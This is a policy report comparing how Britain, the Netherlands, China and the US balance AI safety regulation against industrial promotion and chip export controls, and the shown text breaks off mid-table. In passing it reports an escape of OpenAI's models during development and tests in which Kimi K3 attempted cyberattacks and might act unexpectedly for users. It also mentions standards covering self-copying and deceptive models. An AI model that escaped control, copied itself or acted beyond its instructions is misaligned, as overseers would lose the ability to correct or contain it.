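The comparison does not rule out harm from some European regulation, since Britain kept most of the EU's data protection law. The economists Jia, Jin and Wagman found that venture investment in EU technology companies fell relative to American ones after that law took effect in 2018. Regulation may therefore make it harder for Europe to catch up, but repealing the AI Act would not provide the capital or electricity that Europe lacks.

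### Britain's approach: testing without a power to block

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China and the EU were among those that signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI, and leading companies agreed to let governments test models before release. Britain set up the AI Safety Institute to do the testing, but the institute has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release.

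In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on crime and national security rather than bias or freedom of speech. It also signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A similar agreement with OpenAI that July covered possible investment in British data centres and sharing information with the institute. Neither agreement is legally binding. The institute is part of the technology department, which also seeks investment from these companies, a dual role much like that of the US Commerce Department.

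The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to regulate "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ministers have repeatedly put off the bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. Delaying a bill for the second reason is regulatory competition, because ministers would not have that fear if the companies could not go elsewhere. In June 2025 ministers delayed the bill by at least another year, this time to prepare a broader one that would also deal with copyright.

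There is a serious case for testing AI models without the power to block their release. Companies may share more with testers who cannot delay their products, and the testers do not have to weigh dangers against economic effects. Their results are useful even if no release is blocked. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which reported in March 2026 that a full attempt by an AI model to attack a simulated company network cost about £65. In 18 months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress on that attack to completing more than half of it. Organisations that defend real networks can use such findings to decide how quickly to fix known flaws.

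But someone still has to decide what to do when a model does badly on a test. When the institute and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, they found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. They published this on July 23, 2026, when Moonshot was planning to release the model's weights by July 27. They could warn people but could not make the company delay the release. A British law would not have helped much either, since anyone can download the weights from abroad.

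A law could make a real difference with a company that has staff, customers and data centres in Britain. Without one, if the institute found a serious danger in such a company's model, a minister would have to ask the company to hold the model back, perhaps while negotiating with it over a new data centre. The institute leaves the conflict between safety and growth to the minister, who would face it in an emergency and without published criteria. The US government was in a similar position when it used an export order against Anthropic. Delaying a law is reasonable while testers are learning what they can measure reliably, but that reason has weakened as their tests have improved.

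### ASML's machines and the Dutch controls

The Netherlands has a different conflict, because it hosts ASML, the leading maker of *lithography* machines. These shine light through a mask that carries part of a circuit's pattern, shrink the image, and print it on a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. A factory repeats this for dozens of layers. The smallest feature that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

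feature size = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k depends on the factory's process. A good value for k is about 0.3.

- **Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines** use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Water between the lens and the wafer raises the aperture to 1.35, so the smallest feature is about 43 nanometres.
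- **Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines**, which only ASML makes, use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With an aperture of 0.33, the smallest feature is about 12 nanometres.

Factories can print finer patterns with DUV by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and spoils more chips. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes advanced chips for Huawei this way.

Dutch controls have followed American pressure. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China, and ASML has never delivered one there. After talks with the United States and Japan, the government began requiring export licences for newer immersion machines in September 2023. A year later it extended the requirement to two older models that the United States had already restricted.

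ASML is the largest company in the Netherlands, according to *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026). The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports and also treats it as a national champion. In 2024, after ASML hinted that it might expand abroad, the government tried to keep it by promising €2.5 billion for housing, transport and education around ASML's home city, Eindhoven.

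China accounted for 33 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to AlgeriaTech's *Beyond EUV*. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is now at risk. The two figures are consistent if China's share is falling, as ASML forecast in January 2026. It expected sales of €34 billion to €39 billion for the year, with about 20 percent, or roughly €7 billion to €8 billion, coming from China.

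### What the MATCH Act would require of allies

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would put a deadline on this pressure. In its April 2026 form, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), it worked as follows:

1. US officials list the chipmaking equipment that matters most and the Chinese factories of greatest concern.
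2. Allies that make such equipment have 150 days to stop selling it anywhere in China, and to stop supplying or servicing the listed factories. Officials can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
3. If an ally does not act, the United States applies its own controls to that country's machines. It can claim jurisdiction over any machine with American content, however little, or restrict the American parts inside.
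4. If the ally later adopts equivalent controls, the United States can lift its own.

The threat is real because ASML's machines use light sources made in California. The version of the MATCH Act that Congress added to its annual defence bill on December 8 keeps the 150 days, requires licences for servicing Chinese factories, exempts foreign-owned factories in China, and expires after five years, according to *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026).

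The rule on servicing could have the fastest effect because lithography machines, unlike chips, do not work well for long without their maker's help. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), which supports the bill, says that China has imported hundreds of Dutch immersion machines and that they need constant servicing. Ending that servicing would weaken factories that bought their machines legally years ago.

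Supporters also want fairness for American toolmakers, which face stricter limits than their foreign competitors. That argument is stronger for restricting Japanese suppliers of other equipment than for restricting ASML, because no American company makes immersion lithography machines and a lost ASML sale would not go to an American rival. The case for restricting ASML therefore has to rest on security. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that the bill would also write into law controls that an administration can now change at will. That would make it much harder for a president to trade them away, as happened with the controls on Nvidia's H20.

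The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the US bill might leave ASML unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The bill's exemption for foreign-owned factories makes a complete loss of that business less likely. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his government also calls the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners. The Netherlands already requires licences for most immersion machines. The dispute is mainly over whether The Hague can still grant some of these licences, and who decides.

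ASML told Dutch members of parliament that the restrictions could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but China had already retaliated against the Netherlands.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese group Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips, and carmakers use hundreds of them in each vehicle. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 law on the supply of goods to take power over the company's major decisions, without taking ownership. It feared that Nexperia's chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. A Dutch court suspended him and gave a trustee control of nearly all Wingtech's shares in Nexperia.

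American pressure also played a part. Nexperia's parent company, Wingtech, was on the US Entity List, so Nexperia came under the US rule on subsidiaries of listed firms. The United States introduced that rule on September 29 and later suspended it in its truce with China. Court documents showed that US officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to win an exemption.

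On October 4 China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The company made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70 percent of its finished chips through a factory in Dongguan. The Dutch government therefore controlled the company's decisions but not its output. Within weeks Honda had stopped production in Mexico and cut it in the United States and Canada.

The Dutch government had used a law meant to protect the supply of essential goods, and doing so helped cause a shortage. The government could argue that Europe would have been more exposed if Nexperia had moved its remaining factories to China. China began allowing some exports again in November, and on November 19 the Dutch government suspended its order. By then Nexperia's Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in a dispute over payment, so carmakers still could not count on getting their chips.

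## China: strict rules, state support and limits on foreign chips

The Chinese government controls its companies much more closely than the American, European or British governments do, but it faces the same choice between promoting AI and restraining it. Developers need official approval before they release most chatbots to the public. The state pays for chips and data centres, yet it has kept out many of the Nvidia chips that developers want to buy.

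### What the law requires before release

China has no single law comparable to the EU's AI Act. Its cabinet, the State Council, planned one in 2023 and 2024 but left it out of its 2025 legislative plan. Most of the binding rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also censors the internet. The most important are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC issued in July 2023 with six other government bodies.

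The measures cover services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China. Some duties apply only to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include most public chatbots. A company that wants to launch one goes through these steps:

1. It checks its training data and tests the model's answers against an official standard.
2. It registers its algorithm and sends a security assessment to the CAC's provincial office.
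3. The provincial office and then the national CAC review the application, and officials can test the model themselves.
4. The CAC adds the service to a public list, and the company can open it to everyone.

Chinese regulators call this a filing, but it works like a licence because the company has to wait for the listing. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public on August 31, 2023, two weeks after the measures took effect. By the end of March 2025, the CAC had registered 346 services.

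Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content with hidden information in the file and, in many cases, a mark that people can see or hear. Social media platforms have to look for the hidden information and warn users when they find it. Users can ask for a file without the visible mark if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider keeps a record for at least six months.

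An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect on January 1, 2026 added an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing, and to improving ethical rules, risk monitoring and supervision. Like the US Export Control Reform Act, it does not rank its aims. It also does not set any test for frontier models.

### Political control compared with safety

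Much of what Chinese regulators test is political. The standard for step 1, which a government standards committee published in February 2024, lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", which include subversion and separatism but also terrorism and pornography. The others concern discrimination, business secrets and unfair competition, people's legal rights, and reliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. A national standard with a similar approach replaced this standard in November 2025.

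Under the 2024 standard, a company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a separate list of forbidden ones, but no more than 5 percent of those on another list, which includes questions about China's political system and history. To pass, a chatbot therefore has to discuss politics in a way that officials accept rather than avoid the subject altogether.

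A model can pass these tests and still be dangerous. The 31 risks do not include hacking, biological weapons or escape from human control. The 2024 text tells companies to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware and weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of this. The government-backed *AI Safety Governance Framework*, updated to a second version in September 2025, discusses loss of control and weapons knowledge at more length, but it is guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

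In British and American tests, the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed the whole simulated break-in once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Moonshot warned in its release notes that K3 might make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions were ambiguous. Chinese law does not clearly cover the release of such a model's weights, because the 2023 measures apply to services for the mainland public, and a foreign company that downloads the weights runs its own service.

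Some Chinese rules do protect people from ordinary harm. Labels can expose a fraudster's fake video as well as a political rumour. In December 2025 the CAC proposed requiring providers of companion chatbots to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a person take over a conversation when a user talks about suicide. Some American states have passed laws on the same problem. A classifier that blocks banned political content can also block instructions for making a bomb. But a regulator that mainly checks for political content may not find out whether a model can hack into a bank's systems.

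### What officials softened in 2023

The CAC published a draft of the generative AI measures in April 2023, and the final version three months later was much easier on companies.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final version, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No exemption | Exempt if the public gets no service |
| Accuracy of answers | Content had to be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy |
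| Training data | Providers had to guarantee its truth and accuracy | Providers take effective measures to improve them |
| Security assessment before release | All services for the public | Services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
| After a banned answer | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the model, with no fixed deadline |
| Fines specific to the measures | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

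Some of these changes corrected bad rules. No developer can guarantee that a language model's answers are always true, so that requirement would have been unworkable even if officials had no interest in growth. The exemption for research looks more like promotion, because it lets laboratories build and test powerful models without approval. Because of the exemption, the measures do not address accidents during development, such as the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026.

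The signatories of the final version included the industry ministry, the science ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency. All three are responsible for promoting the growth of Chinese technology, and they added articles encouraging innovation and the sharing of computing power. Officials relaxed the requirements on accuracy and paperwork but kept political control, leaving the ban on content that incites subversion or harms national unity unchanged.

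### How the state supports AI

In August 2025 the State Council set out its AI Plus programme to spread AI through six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It set targets for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, but did not define how officials should measure this. Because the programme is built around adoption, it can succeed with models a few months behind the best, provided that China has enough chips to run them.

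Local governments help pay for computing. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) of *compute vouchers*, which cover part of what companies pay to rent chips. Other cities have similar schemes. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that provinces such as Gansu and Guizhou were cutting electricity bills by up to half for some data centres, but only those that used Chinese chips. Those chips reportedly need 30 to 50 percent more electricity than Nvidia's H20 for the same work. A data centre that used 50 percent more electricity at half the price would still pay 25 percent less.

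The central government invests in chipmaking through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, often called the Big Fund. It raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024, slightly more than the first two rounds combined. A separate state fund for AI started in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan.

The AI Plus document also backs open-source AI and encourages universities to give students credit for contributing to it. Open-weight models suit a country with too few chips because customers elsewhere run the models on their own computers. They also spread Chinese technology abroad. But anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model or run it without the filters in the developer's own app, so this support works against the state's control over chatbots at home.

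### Nvidia's chips from the buyer's side

When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Beijing began to discourage them. Officials summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the chip and asked companies why they needed it when they could buy Chinese chips. In September the CAC told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, according to the Financial Times. Reuters reported in November that officials had ordered state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips and to remove foreign ones if construction was less than 30 percent complete.

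Developers still had good reasons to want Nvidia's chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips after officials encouraged it to, but technical problems kept it from finishing a training run. The company went back to Nvidia for training and used Huawei's chips for *inference* (running a finished model). A failed training run can waste weeks of work by thousands of connected chips, while a fault during inference affects fewer chips, and inference software is easier to adapt.

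Demand for the H200 was even larger. At the end of 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million for 2026. In January Chinese customs officers were told to block the chips, but later that month officials reportedly gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent conditional approval for more than 400,000. Very few arrived. A House committee released American licence records in November that list the approved chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

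In July 2026 Beijing relaxed its limits slightly. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy some H200s if they stated how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be under 200,000, less than half what Chinese companies had requested, as Zafar (2026) notes in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*. Analysts quoted by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, saw this as temporary relief for a shortage of training chips, with self-sufficiency still the aim.

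The approvals divided the work between Nvidia and Chinese chips as DeepSeek had. Companies could use H200s for training, but Beijing wanted them to prioritize Chinese chips for inference, AsiaOne reports. This protects Chinese chipmakers' sales in the inference market, which grows as AI services gain users, while letting developers use Nvidia's chips for training, where Chinese chips cause the most problems.

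The reported quantities show how much demand Beijing was holding back.

| Stage | H200s |
|---|---|
| Chinese orders reported at the end of 2025 | More than 2 million |
| US approvals by May 2026, including AMD's MI325X | 879,868 |
| Total that Beijing might allow, reported in July | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in early November | About 600,000 |
| Received by several large internet companies by early November | About 10,000 each |

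Even 10,000 chips are useful. At the efficiency it reported, DeepSeek could train its V3 model on them in less than 12 days. But the largest developers now train much bigger models and want to run several experiments at once.

Regulators told companies that they could send the rest of their H200s to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system, Deccan Chronicle reports. A developer in Beijing could in principle use them remotely. But Hong Kong cannot power them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the 600,000 chips there would draw 900 megawatts, roughly a tenth of the city's peak demand.

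Companies have looked for other ways to get computing power. Some H200s reached the mainland through intermediaries, and sellers there were asking more than 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) for a server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Chinese customers also ordered more than 6 million of the less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards. Nvidia may not be able to make more than 3 million for the whole world in 2027, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). One source said buyers might receive only 5 to 10 percent of their orders. For ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, that would be worth about $1.8 billion to $3.5 billion.

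As of early December 2026, Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, and Beijing has not approved large imports of those in Hong Kong. Beijing's policy also holds Chinese developers back more than it used to. While they could freely rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, Beijing could protect Huawei at home without slowing China's best laboratories very much. The US rule on remote access has closed much of that route, so Beijing must now choose between admitting more H200s and accepting slower progress until Chinese factories can make enough chips.

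### China's own export controls

China also restricts its own exports. Its Export Control Law of 2020 lets the government require export licences to protect national security and retaliate against countries it accuses of abusing export controls. The government has used these powers most effectively on rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains that the licence requirements of April 2025, which cover the dysprosium and terbium in high-performance magnets, are still in force.

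The wider rules of October 2025 added five more metals and borrowed from American practice. One would have required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence to export certain products made abroad if listed Chinese rare-earth materials made up at least 0.1 percent of the products' value. Officials would have reviewed applications case by case if the materials were for making chips at 14 nanometres or below, or for AI with potential military uses. This would have given China some control over the supply of materials to chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea, much as the United States has some control over factories that use American tools.

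On November 9, 2026, China extended its one-year suspension of these rules by only two months, to January 10, 2027, while it negotiated a longer trade deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The suspension covers six notices, including some on battery materials and industrial diamonds, according to Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026). Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports that China separately extended its suspension of limits on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States until January 27, 2027.

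Judged by what would turn a refusal into an approval, the October rules are mainly a bargaining tool. China suspended them because of a trade agreement, although the foreign buyers had become no safer. The April licences are harder to classify, since they can keep magnets out of American missiles and also give China something to offer in talks. Both measures work against China's efforts to promote its own industry, because foreign governments are paying for mines and refineries that will compete with Chinese ones.

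### Technology, talent and company sales

China also limits the export of AI technology. In 2020, when Trump was trying to force the sale of TikTok, the Chinese government began requiring export licences for systems that recommend content to users. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to sell TikTok's recommendation algorithm to an American buyer.

A company that moves abroad may still be subject to these controls. Manus, an AI agent developer with Chinese founders, moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to be bought by Meta for more than $2 billion. In January 2026, China's Commerce Ministry said it would review whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exports and foreign investment. In April, the NDRC prohibited the purchase and told the companies to undo it.

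China's restrictions on people are mostly informal. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and other reports said some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. The suspended rare-earth rules, by contrast, would formally forbid Chinese citizens from helping foreign rare-earth projects without permission.

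These measures keep knowledge in China, but they make starting an AI company there riskier. An investor who cannot count on selling a successful company to a foreign buyer will pay less for a share of it. Founders may respond by leaving before they have built anything, which the controls are supposed to prevent.

### Does China regulate AI, and does central control remove the conflict?

A company in Beijing usually needs official approval to release a chatbot, while one in California does not. Some people in American debates are therefore wrong to argue against safety rules on the grounds that China has none. Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones despite needing approval, which counts against the idea that any rule before release will make a country fall behind. The claim that China has no safety rules is closer to the truth for catastrophic risks, where China relies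 mostly on guidance, while California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act put specific duties on frontier developers. Chinese rules are also weaker evidence about the burden of safety testing than they seem, because a developer can filter political answers without delaying the training of its next model.

One argument is that a government with central control does not face a conflict between regulating AI and promoting it. The Chinese Communist Party sets the aims of both the regulators and the industry. Companies can't openly campaign against officials and have little hope of beating them in court. By this argument, the government should be able to choose the best policy and have everyone follow it.

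Central control let the NDRC stop the sale of Manus without waiting for a legislature, and let officials tell three competitors to use Chinese chips for inference. But it does not remove the conflict between developing AI quickly and supporting domestic chipmakers. An order for Nvidia chips speeds up a Chinese model today but may take a customer from Huawei. Like Washington, Beijing has changed course on the H200, moving from orders to keep it out to conditional approvals and then small shipments.

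Officials also depend on the companies for information. When Beijing asked developers how many H200s they needed, each had a reason to exaggerate, much as an American chip company has a reason to play down the danger of a sale. The public sees less of what companies tell officials than it would in the United States, where Congress has released licence records and questioned Nvidia's chief executive under oath. If Chinese officials have misjudged how many chips Huawei can supply, leaving the H200s in Hong Kong is slowing down Chinese AI without helping Chinese chipmakers, and nobody outside the government has the figures to show it.

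## Separating the regulator from the promoter

China still faces the conflict between regulating an industry and promoting it, despite its strong central control. The United States has more often tried the opposite remedy of giving the two tasks to different agencies. Some members of Congress now want to do this with AI chips because the Commerce Department took so long to act against Megaspeed.

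### Nuclear power, aviation and offshore drilling

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging a civilian nuclear industry and licensing its reactors. By the early 1970s, some of the commission's own scientists were accusing it of playing down doubts about emergency cooling systems. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and assigned safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and promotion to a separate agency that was later absorbed by the Department of Energy.

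The NRC inherited the old commission's regulatory staff and some of its attitudes. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. A similar valve had stuck at an Ohio plant in 1977, but nobody had made sure other operators learned from it. The presidential commission on the accident found that the old commission's promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. Much of the later improvement in safety came from reforms after the accident rather than from the split.

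Reactor orders fell from about 40 in 1973 to a handful in 1975, the NRC's first year, mainly because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and costs were rising. Critics nevertheless blame the NRC for the near-halt in building reactors, since it had no duty to consider what the country lost when a good project failed. In 2024, fifty years after the split, Congress made the regulator weigh some of the promoter's concerns again by telling the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

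Congress made a much smaller change to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In May 1996 a plane belonging to the low-cost airline ValuJet crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Three months earlier, FAA staff had suggested making the airline requalify for its operating certificate. That October Congress cut most of the promotional language from the FAA's mandate and made safety its highest priority. The legislators who negotiated the text wrote that they did not intend to change the agency's organisation or functions, only to address public perceptions of a conflict between promotion and safety.

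In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and a House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. The FAA no longer had a duty to promote aviation, but it still lacked the staff and knowledge to check the aircraft without Boeing's help.

The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and policed safety on the rigs. It brought in about $23 billion in 2008. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in US history. A presidential commission found that the pursuit of revenue had taken priority over safety. By October 2011 the department had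 divided the service into separate offices for leasing, safety and revenue. The split removed a conflict of interest, but Congress's auditor found in 2016 that it had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in how the safety office investigated incidents and enforced its rules.

### Commercial satellites

The closest precedent for chips is the transfer of export licensing for satellites from one department to another. In 1996 the Clinton administration finished moving commercial communications satellites from the State Department's munitions list to Commerce's list of civilian goods. American companies often launched these satellites on Chinese rockets, some of which failed. Engineers from two manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, helped investigate the failures without the licences they needed. A congressional committee concluded that their advice could make Chinese missiles more reliable, because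 rockets and missiles share technology. Congress returned satellite licensing to the State Department from March 1999.

American manufacturers then lost part of the world market, but estimates of how much vary widely. By one often-repeated estimate, their share fell from 83 percent before the transfer to about 50 percent by 2008. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents the manufacturers, said it fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. Customers order only about 20 large communications satellites a year, so the share depends heavily on the years chosen and on whether it is measured by orders or revenue. Two large American satellite networks, Iridium and Globalstar, had also inflated the figures for the late 1990s, and the telecommunications crash of 2001 hurt the whole industry.

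A survey by the Air Force and the Commerce Department found a much smaller direct loss. Companies attributed about $600 million a year in lost foreign sales to export controls between 2003 and 2006, roughly 1 percent of the space industry's revenue. That estimate may be too low, because companies do not always know about orders they never had a chance to win. By then a European manufacturer was advertising satellites without controlled American parts, so the rules clearly drove away some customers.

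In 2012 the Defense and State departments reported that Commerce could safely control most of these satellites. In January 2013 Congress gave the President permission to move them, and most returned to Commerce's control in November 2014, but the ban on sending them to China remained.

### How far the precedents apply to chips

Separation worked best at the Interior Department, where one agency had both inspected wells and collected money from them. The 25 percent duty on H200 chips bound for China creates a similar conflict, since the government earns more if BIS approves more chips. This conflict is milder because the customs service collects the money and BIS does not keep it.

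The satellite transfer mostly moved the conflict to Congress. The State Department had less reason to worry about lost sales, so manufacturers took their complaints to Congress and spent 14 years getting the law changed. An independent chip regulator would face the same pressure, and it would still have to weigh competitiveness unless Congress rewrote the 2018 Act.

A split would also do little to stop the President from bargaining with chip controls. The White House made the H20 restriction part of its trade talks, and it could put the same pressure on any agency whose head the President appoints. Chip controls also lack the public failures that forced nuclear and aviation regulators to improve, since officials in Washington may never learn that a Chinese weapons laboratory is using an American chip.

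The satellite figures are a poor guide to what chip controls would cost. European companies could supply comparable satellites within a few years, whereas no foreign company now makes enough chips to replace Nvidia's. The satellite figures will become more useful if Huawei starts exporting chips in large numbers.

### Fixing the limits in law

Congress can also leave BIS where it is and take some decisions out of its hands. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025 as the administration prepared to license H200 sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). In June 2026 he offered a version for the annual defence bill, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33 Offered by Mr. Mast of Florida* (2026).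 It treated two groups of data-centre chips differently if the buyer was in China, Russia or another "country of concern", or had its headquarters or parent there:

- **Restricted chips:** BIS "shall deny all licenses". These chips have a TPP of at least 21,000, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 21. Chips first marketed after January 1, 2026 are restricted at much lower levels, such as a TPP of 4,800.
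- **Other covered chips:** BIS can license these one application at a time, but has to send each proposed licence to Congress at least 30 days before approving it. This group includes the H200 and the H20.

The 2026 date rules out new fast chips designed to fit the limit, as BIS's January rule already does. The amendment does not cover chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres. Whether the Act covers a graphics card could therefore depend on how Nvidia describes it, although BIS's existing rules would still apply.

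BIS would have to certify with each licence that the buyer does not support China's military or intelligence services, and that the sale will not reduce the American lead in installed computing power or the supply of chips to American buyers. It would also have to give Congress the analysis behind these claims. Congress could then block the sale by joint resolution. FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill, compares this to the review Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. This power is weak because the President can veto a joint resolution. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way, and Trump vetoed three attempts in 2019. The review would be more useful for making officials explain a sale before the chips leave.

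Mast's amendment would also have cancelled existing licences and frozen new ones until 14 days after Commerce gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. It set no deadline for the strategy, so the department could have ended the freeze within weeks or kept it going for years. In the strategy, the department would have had to assess whether access to American chips would make China slow the development of its own, a central claim in the case for selling chips to China.

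### The December defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on December 8. The bill now includes a version of the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report that Chris McGuire, the former White House official who favours strict controls, said the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. He said it would also make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips, which would settle much of the doubt about the bureau's power to require them.

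Congress would get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The bill would also limit total shipments of the relevant chips to China and Macau to half of those for use in the United States, according to *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. BIS's January rule has a similar cap, but BIS could not raise a cap that Congress had written into law.

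On December 9 the bill still needed votes in both chambers and the President's signature. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so sponsors of other measures try to attach them to it. These attempts sometimes fail, as with the GAIN AI Act in 2025.

The Blackwell ban would change little at first, because BIS already applies a presumption of denial to those chips. Its main effect would be to prevent the President from allowing sales to China without going back to Congress. In August 2025 he said he might let Nvidia sell China a slower Blackwell.

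Opponents can fairly object that a fixed limit becomes outdated. The satellite law stayed in force after much of the case for it had weakened, and Mast's amendment would have stopped BIS from changing its technical limits until two years after the strategy. An 18-month ban is easier to defend because Congress has to reconsider it. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, the ban will end in about June 2028. By then, at the recent rate of improvement, Nvidia's best chip will be about twice as fast as today's, so selling a Blackwell would carry less risk than it does now.

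The loss of diplomatic flexibility is a more serious drawback. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China objected when the three measures moved toward inclusion in the defence bill in July. China's suspension of wider rare-earth controls expires on January 10, and a president who cannot offer Blackwell chips has less to trade for an extension. But Beijing gains little by withholding magnets to obtain chips that the President has no power to release.

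### What the Chip Security Act would require

Limits on sales to China do not stop a buyer in Malaysia from passing its chips on to buyers there. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check on chips after export. The June version, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33 Offered by Mr. Huizenga of Michigan* (2026), gave Commerce 210 days to recommend methods to Congress and a year to issue a final rule. Exported data-centre chips would then need a "chip security mechanism" that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them.

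The mechanism can be outside the chip, such as periodic audits at the data centre or regular statements from a trusted American operator that all its chips are accounted for. The text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, new hardware or anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity. It also exempts chips in the United States. This answers much of Nvidia's objection to "backdoors", but it also lets Commerce choose a weak method.

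The June version also kept Commerce's dual role. The department could waive the requirements if they placed an "undue burden" on American competitiveness, if they were inconsistent with national security, and if its other powers had failed to deal with competing foreign chips. It would have to consult three other departments and send Congress a quantitative analysis 30 days beforehand. Those conditions would make a casual waiver difficult, but the department that promotes chip sales would still decide whether to propose one.

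### Which checks could work within a year

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) assessed ten checks that they think the government, exporters or independent auditors could introduce in about a year. The table's ratings of how reliably each check would detect a violation are their judgements, not test results.

| Check | Verifies | Rating | A way round it |
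|---|---|---|---|
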